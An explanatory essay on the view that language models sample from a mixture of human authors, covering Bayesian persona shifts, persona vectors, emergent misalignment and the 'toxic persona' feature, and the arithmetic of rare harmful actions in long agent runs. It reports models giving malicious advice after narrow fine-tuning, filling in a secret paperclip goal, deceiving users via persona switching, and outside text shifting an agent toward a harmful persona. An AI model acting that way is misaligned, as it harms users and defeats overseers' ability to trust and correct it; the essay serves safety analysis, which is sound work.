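# Sampling from a mixture of human authors: changing personas and rare harmful actions in long agent runs

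## What does it mean to say a language model samples from many authors?

A language model learns to write by predicting text written by a very large number of people. It therefore learns to imitate a population of writers rather than a single one, and each text it generates reads as though some member of that population had written it. Researchers describe this as sampling from a mixture of authors. Some authors in the mixture are malicious, careless or unstable, which matters more when the model operates a computer than when it drafts a paragraph for someone to read.

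### From predicting text to taking actions

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a language model as a conditional probability distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token given the tokens so far (the context). To generate text, a program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Nearly all the probability is on one word after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over thousands after "My brother is", so two runs from the same opening can differ at the next word and end as quite different documents.

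The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the network processes human text, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. In post-training, developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and optimise the Assistant's replies towards what they want. According to the hypothesis described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), this mostly refines one of the many characters that the base model can produce.

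An agent also needs a program that places a task and a list of tools in the model's context. The model continues the text, for example with a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command and appends the output as an observation, and the model continues from the longer text. This loop repeats until the task ends, and one complete run is called a rollout. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about chatbots, but they observed that once a role-playing model can send an email, the difference between an agent that acts for itself and one that only plays such a character "starts to look a little moot".

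### The mixture and Bayes' rule

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent version of the argument that learning to predict text leads a model to sample from many authors. Every piece of human text was written by someone with particular emotions, beliefs and goals, but the training data doesn't label these. The probability that a person would write a given sentence in a given context is therefore an average over all the people who might be writing, with each person weighted by how probable they are in that context. Training minimises the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) from the corpus distribution to the model's distribution. If the data is representative and training is carried to its limit, the model learns the same average.

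The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so giving zero probability to anything in the corpus would make the loss infinite. Pre-training therefore pushes the model to give a rare author a low probability, but not to drop an author for being rare or unpleasant.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the mixture as

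P(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(x)

where x is a whole text, Pᵢ(x) is the probability that author i would write it, and wᵢ is the mixture weight, the share of probability that belongs to author i before any text has appeared. The weights add up to one. Authors can also go into groups. If all the ill-behaved ones go into a group B with total weight w, and everyone else into a group A, the formula becomes P(x) = w·B(x) + (1 − w)·A(x).

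Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that the mixture holds two office workers. A is even-tempered and writes a rude message 2% of the time. B is spiteful, writes a rude message 40% of the time, and has a weight of 1%. Once some text x is on the page, Bayes' rule gives B a new weight:

w(x) = w·B(x) / [w·B(x) + (1 − w)·A(x)]

It is easier to work with odds, which start at 1 to 99 on B. B is 20 times as likely as A to write a rude message, so each rude message multiplies the odds by 20. Each civil message multiplies them by 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61.

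| Messages so far | Weight of B | Chance that the next message is rude |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 2.4% |
| one civil | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| ten civil | 0.007% | 2.0% |
| one rude | 16.8% | 8.4% |
| two rude | 80.2% | 32.5% |
| three rude | 98.8% | 39.5% |

Two rude messages are enough to raise the probability of a rude author from 1% to 80%. This change comes entirely from the longer context, since the model's parameters stay the same.

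Wolf and colleagues stress that the mixture is over whole sequences and that its weights do not carry over unchanged to each next response. The formula describes a model that behaves as if someone chose the author once, at the start of the text, with a 1% chance of choosing B, rather than choosing again before every message. A reader has to infer from the writing which author was chosen.

When a model samples from an exact mixture and writes all of the text itself, the weights change within a run, but their average over runs stays the same. In the example, the first message is rude 2.38% of the time, which raises B's weight to 16.8%, and civil the other 97.62%, which lowers it to about 0.6%. The average, counting each outcome by how often it occurs, is exactly the 1% that B started with. But an agent's context also contains text it didn't write, such as error messages, web pages and other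 people's emails, and nothing keeps the average fixed when that text is added.

### Does the formula describe real models?

We learn almost nothing about a language model from the formula alone because, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, one can always split a distribution over texts into components by introducing hidden variables, usually in many ways. The formula becomes a claim about the world only if we also require each component to behave like an author, coherent over a whole document, and the components' weights to change according to Bayes' rule.

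The clearest demonstration is a toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). It uses an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers: A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author, which is close to the equal split in the training data. Articles could contradict one another while each stayed consistent with one author's beliefs. The network also represented the author's type internally, since a linear classifier could recover it with 98% accuracy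 from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

The evidence from real text is less direct. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. They asked it whether it would say various statements, after filling its context with up to 128 such questions already answered in the manner of a particular persona, such as a psychopath. With more examples, the probability of a psychopathic answer rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off. Bayes' rule produces this S-shape when evidence adds up in the log odds. A formula built that way predicted the model's behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of r = 0.98, averaged over five personas.

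The fit had to differ from the office example in one way. In that example, every rude message multiplies the odds by 20, but in Llama the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, so the hundredth example counted for less than the first. Bigelow and colleagues tested only movement towards the unusual persona. If the same discount applies to reassuring evidence, a long record of good behaviour would reduce suspicion of a model more slowly than the table suggests.

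Kang and colleagues also tested how closely models match human writing. If a model has the same distribution as people, human text should be about as probable under the model as the model's own samples are. Across seven pairs of open models, this was nearly true of the base versions. Under the instruction-tuned versions, the model's own output was highly predictable and human text much less so, which fits the view that post-training moves a model away from the mixture and towards a single voice. Neither result is much evidence about rare authors, because a model could match people closely on average and still give a one-in-a-million author far too much or too little weight.

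### Writers, characters and implied authors

"Author" has so far meant three different things: the real writer who typed the text, the characters in it, and whoever seems to be telling the story. Marks and colleagues describe a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes her a lukewarm one. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to track what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and what sort of story this is, which depends on who seems to be telling it.

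Literary critics call this last figure the implied author, a term Wayne Booth introduced in 1961. *Implied Author* (Schmid, 2013) defines it as the image of an author that a work evokes through its style, ideology and aesthetics. It is distinct from the narrator and need not resemble the real author. Schmid's example is the late Tolstoy, who was much less convinced of many of his ideas than his books' implied authors were. Some critics want to drop the concept because they think the implied author is only the reader's construction. That objection has less force for a language model, which, like a reader, has only the text to go on. The components in the mixture are probably best thought of as implied authors and the characters who speak in their works.

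The distinction between authors and characters affects how much harm the mixture contains. A gentle novelist can write a convincing poisoner, so the share of harmful characters in a corpus may be much larger than the share of harmful people. Describing a character in glowing terms can also backfire. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) imagines a prompt that says Jane has an IQ of 9000 and is perfectly honest. Truthful writers do not describe people like that, so the prompt shifts weight towards bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make silly mistakes whenever the plot needs one. Jane should then answer worse than a character described only as smart. The example is a thought experiment, but it follows directly from the reweighting rule, since a prompt is evidence about who is writing and a model need not treat its claims as true.

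### How the idea developed

The Bayesian part came first. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and Raghunathan (2021) proposed an explanation for why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They suggested that predicting a coherent document requires inferring a hidden property shared by the whole document, and that a list of examples triggers the same inference. They called this property a "concept", and it took only a small change to make it a person instead.

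The 2022 essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, separates the simulator, meaning the model together with its sampling procedure, from the simulacra, the characters that appear when it runs. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a summary for lay readers, illustrates the difference with the example of predicting the text of a manuscript. A human who badly wanted to get it right might call the librarian at Oxford and ask, while GPT would just predict the text. On this view, goals belong to the characters, and a model with no goals of its own can still produce a character with many.

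Andreas's paper, published that December, put the idea in terms that machine-learning researchers could test. The following March, Nardo restated it as a prior over text-generating processes, which a prompt updates in a roughly Bayesian way. Nardo also pointed out that a good character and a bad character pretending to be good will write the same text for as long as the pretence lasts. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, so no amount of such text helps to tell them apart.

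Sampling from a mixture does not imply Nardo's other conjecture, that long conversations end with the model writing as the pretender. Nardo reasoned that one hostile line rules out the sincere character, while no polite line rules out the pretender. But if the pretender has any chance of turning hostile at each line, every polite line is slight evidence against it. On average, these small decreases in the pretender's probability balance the rare large increase from a hostile line, as in the office example. Real models might still behave as Nardo feared, but for some other reason.

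Shanahan and colleagues brought the vocabulary into the academic literature two months later. They describe a chatbot as holding a "superposition of simulacra", meaning a probability distribution over the characters consistent with the conversation so far. They take no position on whether the network represents those characters internally.

### Two kinds of inconsistency

A persona is the character or author whose behaviour the model is reproducing at a given moment. It can be inconsistent in two ways.

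The sampled author can differ between rollouts. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object usually hasn't settled on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player asks for the reveal a second time, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Kang and colleagues make the same point about people. A short description leaves most of a person open, so two runs from the same description will fill in the rest differently and may contradict each other. They say this is not a model error, because an accurate mixture should produce such differences.

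The persona can also change within a single rollout, for more varied reasons. Early in a run, the context may fit several authors, and a word sampled by chance can make one of them more likely. An outside message can do the same. Human documents also change voice partway through, as when a second person joins a thread or a villain enters a scene, and a good predictor will reproduce these changes. Other changes are mistakes. Andreas quotes a GPT-3 sample whose narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls her making it for them throughout childhood. Kang and colleagues warn that base models may fail to track a speaker's internal state over long contexts.

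The two kinds have different consequences for an agent. Suppose one author in a thousand would wreck the project out of spite if given the chance. If a rollout in effect draws its author once and keeps it, about one rollout in a thousand gets the saboteur, and the rest are safe from sabotage however long they run. If the persona can be drawn again at any step, a rollout of several thousand actions has several thousand chances to draw the saboteur, and drawing it once may be enough to wreck the project.

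## Do trained models contain many characters, some of them harmful?

A trained model can act as a saboteur in a long run only if it can still produce that character. Pre-training should give every kind of author in the corpus some weight, but companies also post-train the models they deploy as agents, which might have removed characters other than the intended one or only made them rarer. Both the text these models write and what researchers find inside them suggest that the other characters are still there. It is much harder to say how much weight the harmful ones have.

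### The persona selection model

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the Assistant is one refined character among many in a language model. The others include real people, fictional villains and AI systems from science fiction. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the trained model behaves.

Based on the hypothesis, Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to give answer y to request x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in reply to x. In terms of the mixture, each training example is evidence about who is writing, so it raises the weights of authors who would have written y and lowers the rest. This resembles the office example, except that the change is now in the parameters and carries over to every later run. They cite a result that fits this prediction, in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds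 also began to state that the United States has 38 states. The two topics are unrelated, but someone writing in the nineteenth century might have used those names and given that number.

### What post-trained models write

AI assistants sometimes write as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such answers, so Marks and colleagues take them as traces of the human characters in the pre-training data. That seems right, but these anecdotes only show that one character has human habits, which doesn't establish that the model contains many characters.

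Models can play different characters on request. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), agents running on several language models wrote 145,090 posts and comments under assigned personas. For the 43 personas with at least 25 texts each, a classifier identified the right persona 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. When trained and tested only on the output of one model, Gemma, it reached 50.8%. Subject matter may explain part of the classifier's accuracy, since a persona who owns a boat will write about boats regardless of temperament.

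Stronger evidence comes from cases where nobody asks the model to play a character. Claude Opus 4.6, given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting, treated the sentence as a line in a programming notebook's data file and wrote the rest of the file. When users ask an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output can degenerate into text that resembles pre-training data. In both cases the model stops behaving like the Assistant and behaves much like the base model, which would be unlikely if post-training had erased the base model's behavior.

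Post-training does affect more than the Assistant's own lines, though. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that assigned one task to heads and another to tails, and stopped just before the result of the coin flip. Heads led to a probability question about dice, and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. They then ran 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it avoids and running each pair with heads and tails swapped. The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50% of the time.

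Predicting human text gives no reason for coins to favour pleasant tasks, so Marks and colleagues count this result as evidence against the view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. The result also suggests that post-training changes what the model tends to write in voices other than the Assistant's. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) likewise treats the distribution over characters as uneven, with the Assistant in a special position.

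### What researchers find inside the network

If post-training mostly selects among existing characters, the network should keep using the internal representations it learned in pre-training. It largely does. Marks and colleagues report that tools for reading a base model's internal features usually still work on the post-trained version, and they cite a study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers could detect emotion as accurately from the internal states of base models as from those of instruction-tuned models. However, reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are.

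The internal states in question are lists of numbers, called activations, that the network computes for each token. A direction in the space of activations can correspond to a personality trait. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, recount, Chen and colleagues used this in 2025 to find what they called persona vectors. They prompted a model to display a trait and, separately, to suppress it, and recorded the activations in both conditions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the calculation as a difference between two averages:

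v = (mean activation in responses with the trait) − (mean activation in responses without it)

Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it writes. A positive multiple brings out the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Chen and colleagues did this for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

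Prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning can all move a model along the same vectors, which fits the idea that all three change the probabilities of the same set of characters. The vector for evil also breaks down into more specific features, including ones that are active on training text containing insults or psychological manipulation. But the method starts from a trait chosen by researchers, and it cannot show how many characters a model holds or how often an evil one would appear without prompting.

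In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead studied models that had become misaligned to find what had changed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

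To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Training it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data produced 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's average activity rose after the bad fine-tuning, over 44 test questions, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered GPT-4o with each candidate and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

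The most powerful of the ten features was one they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary documents it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction, including sarcastic bad advice, conflict in fan fiction and scathing reviews.

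This is the best evidence that a trained model contains harmful characters from its training text. A few thousand examples of bad car advice could hardly teach a model to behave like a villain on money, politics and medicine, so most of that behaviour must already have been available. In follow-up work, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that other features became less active in the misaligned models and that reactivating some of them restored good behaviour. A mixture would behave in much the same way, because its weights must add up to one and a villain's weight can rise only if the weights of other characters fall. These results don't show how often an unmodified GPT-4o would draw on the toxic persona.

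It is also unclear whether the characters are separate from one another. The formula for the mixture lists authors one by one, whereas persona vectors work more like dials, and they are not independent dials either. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which three open models each played 275 roles. Between four and nineteen directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation in activations. (The main one, the Assistant Axis, runs from Assistant-like roles to ghosts and demons.)

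Beckmann and Butlin distinguish roles, which a model can play briefly, from personas, which are stable profiles that recur without explicit prompting. They hold that models can imitate Charles Darwin but have no Darwin persona, while an "evil" persona probably does exist. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on dangerous advice about extreme sports shift models in highly correlated directions, and a model made to play Voldemort thoroughly enough drifts to the same region. They call this evidence partial. If they are right, the harmful part of the mixture is more like one region that many contexts can lead to than thousands of distinct harmful characters.

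### How common are harmful authors?

One could try to estimate w, the weight of the harmful group, by counting harmful texts or harmful people. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label a million pages from each of three web datasets, the largely unfiltered Common Crawl and the filtered C4 and FineWeb. They called a page toxic if it promoted harm, and topical if it only discussed a harmful subject, as a news report or medical article would. For individual writers, *Nautilus* magazine reports a figure from a study of Reddit users presented at a 2023 conference. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults.

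| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Toxic pages in Common Crawl | 4.1% |
| Toxic pages in FineWeb | 3.9% |
| Toxic pages in C4 | 2.1% |
| Reddit users who post severely toxic comments | about 3% |
| Adults with psychopathy, all measures | 4.5% |
| Adults with psychopathy, standard clinical checklist | 1.2% |

These figures all fall between 1% and 5%, but they measure such different things that the agreement is probably a coincidence. The psychopathy estimate is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9% and individual samples ranging from 0% to 21%. The average is 1.9% in samples from the general community, 8.1% among students and 12.9% among employees of certain organisations. Psychopathy also describes personality traits, such as a lack of remorse, and many people who have it never commit a crime.

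More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual content, which is weak evidence about whether their authors would damage a server. The categories closest to the harm an agent might do are hate and violence, at 0.2%, and illegal activities, at 0.8%. Filtering hardly changes their combined share, which is about 1% in C4 and slightly more in FineWeb. The filters for those datasets rely on lists of forbidden words, which catch pornography much better than they catch a politely worded guide to fraud. Developers may apply better filters, so public datasets only roughly indicate what a commercial model was trained on.

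Even a perfect count would not give w. Training weights authors by how much they write, and the 3% of Reddit users who post severely toxic comments might produce much more or much less than 3% of the words. Most of what a malicious person writes is also ordinary. A count of toxic pages misses an embezzler's routine emails about the quarterly accounts, while a count of psychopaths includes people who have never written anything harmful. Conversely, people who aren't malicious also write villainous text. Fiction has a surplus of villains, and the toxic persona feature responds to quotations, but the person quoting a villain may be a novelist or a journalist.

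The largest difficulty is that the weight of harmful characters depends on context. Mendu and colleagues also had six base models continue the openings of 10,376 passages. The result was judged toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic, compared with 9.6% when it was safe. Neither figure is a general rate, because the researchers chose passages and break points where harm was likely to follow. They also judged each toxic opening together with its continuation, so the 76% partly reflects the toxicity of the openings. Still, the reweighting rule predicts a large gap. For an agent, the relevant weight of harmful characters is their weight given its own context, which could be far above or far below their share of the corpus.

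An agent's context usually makes clear that the writer is an AI. That should reduce the weight of spiteful Reddit users and increase that of fictional AIs, many of which behave badly. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a cliché of stories about AI takeover. The phrase presupposed a secret goal, so we can't tell from this example how often one would appear without prompting, but it does show that the character came from those stories. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who increased the share of text about badly behaved AIs in the pre-training data and got a worse-behaved assistant after post-training. The harmful share of the corpus therefore matters, even though nobody can calculate w from it.

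### Do characters explain everything a model does?

Some outputs don't read like the work of any plausible author. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised. People rarely reverse themselves over simple arithmetic. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining two incompatible expectations of the Assistant, that it answers "no" to apparent trick questions and that it knows arithmetic. They compare the network to an actor given contradictory stage directions.

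They similarly explain mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know any better, and the character is still a character. Likewise, a network may simulate a competent Assistant badly because it lacks the ability to do it well.

These replies are plausible, but very little could refute the hypothesis if human-like behaviour supports it and all other behaviour counts as a character played badly. Predictions made before an experiment would be stronger evidence than explanations offered afterwards. The mistakes can also do damage without any harmful character being involved, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder, and no estimate of w would include that damage.

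Marks and colleagues have a deeper doubt of their own, about where a model's agency comes from. By agency they mean having preferences about the future and acting to bring them about. They set out a range of views, which would lead to quite different expectations about rare harm:

- On the operating-system view, the network is a neutral simulator and all agency belongs to the characters it simulates. Deliberate harm then has to come from a character, either a rare one or an Assistant that has turned out badly.
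- On the shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. Harm would then depend on when dropping the act served those goals, and counting villains in the training text would be no help in predicting it.
- On the router view, which lies in between, post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.

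They illustrate the last of these with a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, both characters are honest, but the system as a whole deceives its users. A router could cause harm in the same way even if no character in the mixture is harmful. It would also depart from Bayes' rule, because the switch to Bob depends on what training rewarded rather than on who would probably be writing.

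The evidence does not settle the question. The notebook file that Claude Opus 4.6 produced counts against a strong shoggoth view, because a network with its own goals might be expected to show them outside conversations too. The coin-flip result fits several views. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters.

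The answer may also change as post-training grows. Reinforcement learning can train a network to play superhuman chess from random parameters and without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a human character to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect more of this training to leave more room for agency that does not come from such a character, although they had not noticed their hypothesis becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training expanded considerably. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is confident that the hypothesis is an important part of the explanation for how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will hold for future models.

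## How does a small chance per action add up over thousands of actions?

If harm does come from rare characters, working out the risk of a long run requires knowing both how much weight they have and how long the model stays with the same author. For example, an agent with a one in 100,000 chance of doing harm at each action could have a chance of almost one in ten, or only one in a thousand, of doing harm somewhere in 10,000 actions, depending on how long it stays with each author.

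### Three ways of drawing the author

In an invented example, a mixture contains one erratic author with weight w = 0.001. Each of this author's actions has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the other authors never do harm. An agent built on the mixture runs for 10,000 actions.

If the model draws a new author at every step, the chance of harm at each step is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The steps are independent, so the chance of at least one harmful act is

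1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10000 ≈ 9.5%

If the model instead draws one author at the start and keeps that author throughout, 999 runs in 1,000 get an ordinary author and stay harmless however long they last. The remaining run gets the erratic author, who is practically certain to do harm within 10,000 actions. The chance of harm is therefore 0.1%, and a longer run cannot raise it above w.

Human documents often change voice partway through, so the model might also keep an author for a while and then draw another. Say it does so every 100 steps. The erratic author gets through 100 steps without harm 36.6% of the time (0.99^100), so each block of 100 steps has a 0.001 × 0.634 = 0.000634 chance of containing harm. Over 100 blocks, that gives

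1 − (1 − 0.000634)^100 ≈ 6.1%

The same calculation works for any block length:

| Steps with the same author | Chance of any harm in the run | Average number of harmful acts in a run that has any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the expected number of harmful acts per run, which is 0.1 in every row. This number doesn't depend on how long an author stays, because each of the 10,000 steps has the same average chance of a harmful act, 0.00001, in every row. If one author stays for the whole run, the harm is concentrated in one run in a thousand, with about a hundred harmful acts in that run.

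In *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compare what a language model samples at each token (1 for the chosen token, 0 for every other) with the probabilities it gave beforehand. They prove that, for language models in general, the sum of these differences over a whole text averages zero, even when the model decides where the text ends. Applied to actions, the same argument shows that the expected number of harmful acts equals the sum of the chances at each step, averaged over runs, however strongly those chances depend on earlier steps.

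A measure of risk based on that number rates all five rows as equally risky. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbot attacks that unfold over several messages, uses such a measure, defining the risk of a conversation as the expected number of unsafe turns. Whether that is a fault depends on the harm. If an agent sends money to a thief, a hundred transfers are about a hundred times as bad as one. If it deletes the only copy of a database, later deletions hardly matter, and the chance of any harm is the better guide.

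### What a clean record shows

The hazard at a given step is the probability that the agent takes its first harmful action at that step, given that it has taken none so far. A run is harmless only if every step is harmless, so the chance of a harmless run is the product of (1 − hazard) over all the steps.

With a new author at every step, the hazard is always 0.00001, since earlier steps carry no information about who is writing now. With one author for the whole run, they do. After n harmless steps, Bayes' rule gives the erratic author a weight of

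w(n) = w·0.99^n / [w·0.99^n + (1 − w)]

and the hazard at the next step is 0.01 × w(n).

| Harmless steps so far | Hazard at the next step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 273,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 15 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.3 billion |

The hazard halves about every 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a familiar warning about long tasks that uses the same number, which is that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of getting 69 steps right. Here the number is reassuring, because an erratic author has an even chance of being exposed within 69 steps.

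The erratic author's rate of harm is still 1% after 1,000 steps, but a run with no harmful actions by then is very unlikely to have this author. Demographers see the same effect in death rates, which can level off or fall with age even when nobody's own risk is falling, because the frailest people die first.

Researchers who study ordinary task failure face the same ambiguity. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, as atoms decay, where the clock is the time a human would need for the task. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later withdrew that hypothesis. The newer analyses fit a curve in which the chance of surviving to length t is

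S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

where s sets the scale and a shape κ below 1 means a falling hazard. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), one analysis puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans.

But those curves come from comparing different tasks. If some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, agents fail early on the nearly impossible ones, and the hazard seems to fall even if it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proposes running an agent many times on the same task to separate this effect from a real fall within the task. For harm by rare authors, this would remove the differences between tasks but not the differences between runs. If each run has one author, the differences between runs are enough to make the hazard fall.

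Other results seem to point the opposite way. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models, found that success often dropped faster with task length than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies about 33% on tasks four times as long if errors were independent, but it managed only 22.2%. The study attributes this to persistent errors, since an agent that starts on a wrong approach tends to continue with it.

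That explanation isn't quite enough by itself. If a long task is four short ones in a row, and failures cluster in the same runs, then more runs should avoid failure altogether, just as the erratic author does harm in fewer runs by staying longer. The success rate should then be above 33%, but it was below. A more likely reason is that long tasks are harder, perhaps from the start. Another model in the study, DeepSeek V3, failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones. These failures were mistakes, so they give little evidence of how the hazard of deliberate harm changes during a run.

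### Why harmful acts come in clusters

No real author is perfectly harmless. Suppose that each ordinary author does harm at one step in a million, and that the model still keeps one author for the whole run. If the very first action is harmful, it is 10,000 times as likely to have come from the erratic author as from a given ordinary one. The odds on the erratic author rise from 1 to 999 to about 10 to 1:

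(0.001 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 91%

After the first harmful action, the chance that the next action is harmful rises more than 800-fold, from about 0.001% to about 0.9%.

The earlier the first harmful act comes, the more likely it is that the erratic author is responsible. If it comes after 230 harmless actions, the erratic author and the ordinary authors are about equally likely to have done it. If it comes after 1,000, the probability that it was the erratic author is only 0.04%, and the act is almost certainly a slip by an ordinary author who will probably not repeat it. An overseer who believed in this mixture should worry far more about a deletion in the first few minutes than about one late in a long and otherwise harmless run.

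Real agents' mistakes cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for the coding agent SWE-agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits to a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after an edit had failed. Some of this drop may occur because edits fail more often on hard tasks. A failed edit can also make the next one harder, for example by breaking the file.

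A language model's only record of which author it "drew" is the text in its context, so a harmful act in that text makes another more likely. The act would have much the same effect if somebody else had put it there. In a person, the first bad act might have helped cause the second or merely revealed a bad character, but this distinction largely disappears for a model that predicts from its context.

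### Can the erratic author take over?

In the office example, B's average weight stayed at 1% after one message because the model sampled from an exact mixture and wrote the text itself. A martingale is a quantity whose average next value always equals its present value. Over a long run, this property limits how often a rare author can come to dominate.

Suppose someone watches the erratic author's weight and stops the run as soon as it reaches 50%, or at the 10,000th action if it never does. As Zhu and colleagues recall, a standard theorem says that a martingale's average value at such a stopping point equals its value at the start, provided the run has a maximum length. The average weight at the stop is therefore still 0.001. Call p the chance that the weight reached 50%. In those runs the weight at the stop is at least 0.5, and in all the others it is at least zero, so

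0.001 ≥ 0.5 × p, and therefore p ≤ 0.2%

The limit is the same for a run of a million actions. For any other threshold c, the limit is w/c. In the example where ordinary authors occasionally slip, the true figure is about 0.12%. This consists of nearly all of the 0.1% of runs that really have the erratic author, and another 0.02% in which an ordinary author slips early enough to be mistaken for the erratic one.

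The theorem limits changes of persona but does not limit harm. If a new author is chosen at every step, the erratic author's weight stays at 0.001, yet the chance of harm over the run is 9.5%. The 0.2% figure also depends on assumptions that real agents break in at least three ways.

The average weight on the erratic author stays fixed only because the model's own samples appear as often as the model predicts. Text from outside, such as web pages, emails and error messages, may not. Ten pieces of text that are each twice as likely in the erratic author's documents as in the others multiply that author's odds by 1,024, which raises the weight from 0.1% to just over 50%. A single harmful command in a log left by another program could have the same effect, if the model treats it as written by the same author as the rest of the text.

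A model can use only what is still in its context. Suppose it keeps one author but sees only the last 100 actions. The hazard falls for the first 100 steps and then stays at about 1 in 273,000, because each new harmless action replaces an old one in the context. The chance of harm in 10,000 actions is then about 3.6%, compared with 0.1% with perfect memory. If a program instead clears the context every 100 steps, the model in effect draws a new author each time, and the chance is the 6.1% calculated earlier. A good summary of the earlier actions could preserve most of the evidence about the author.

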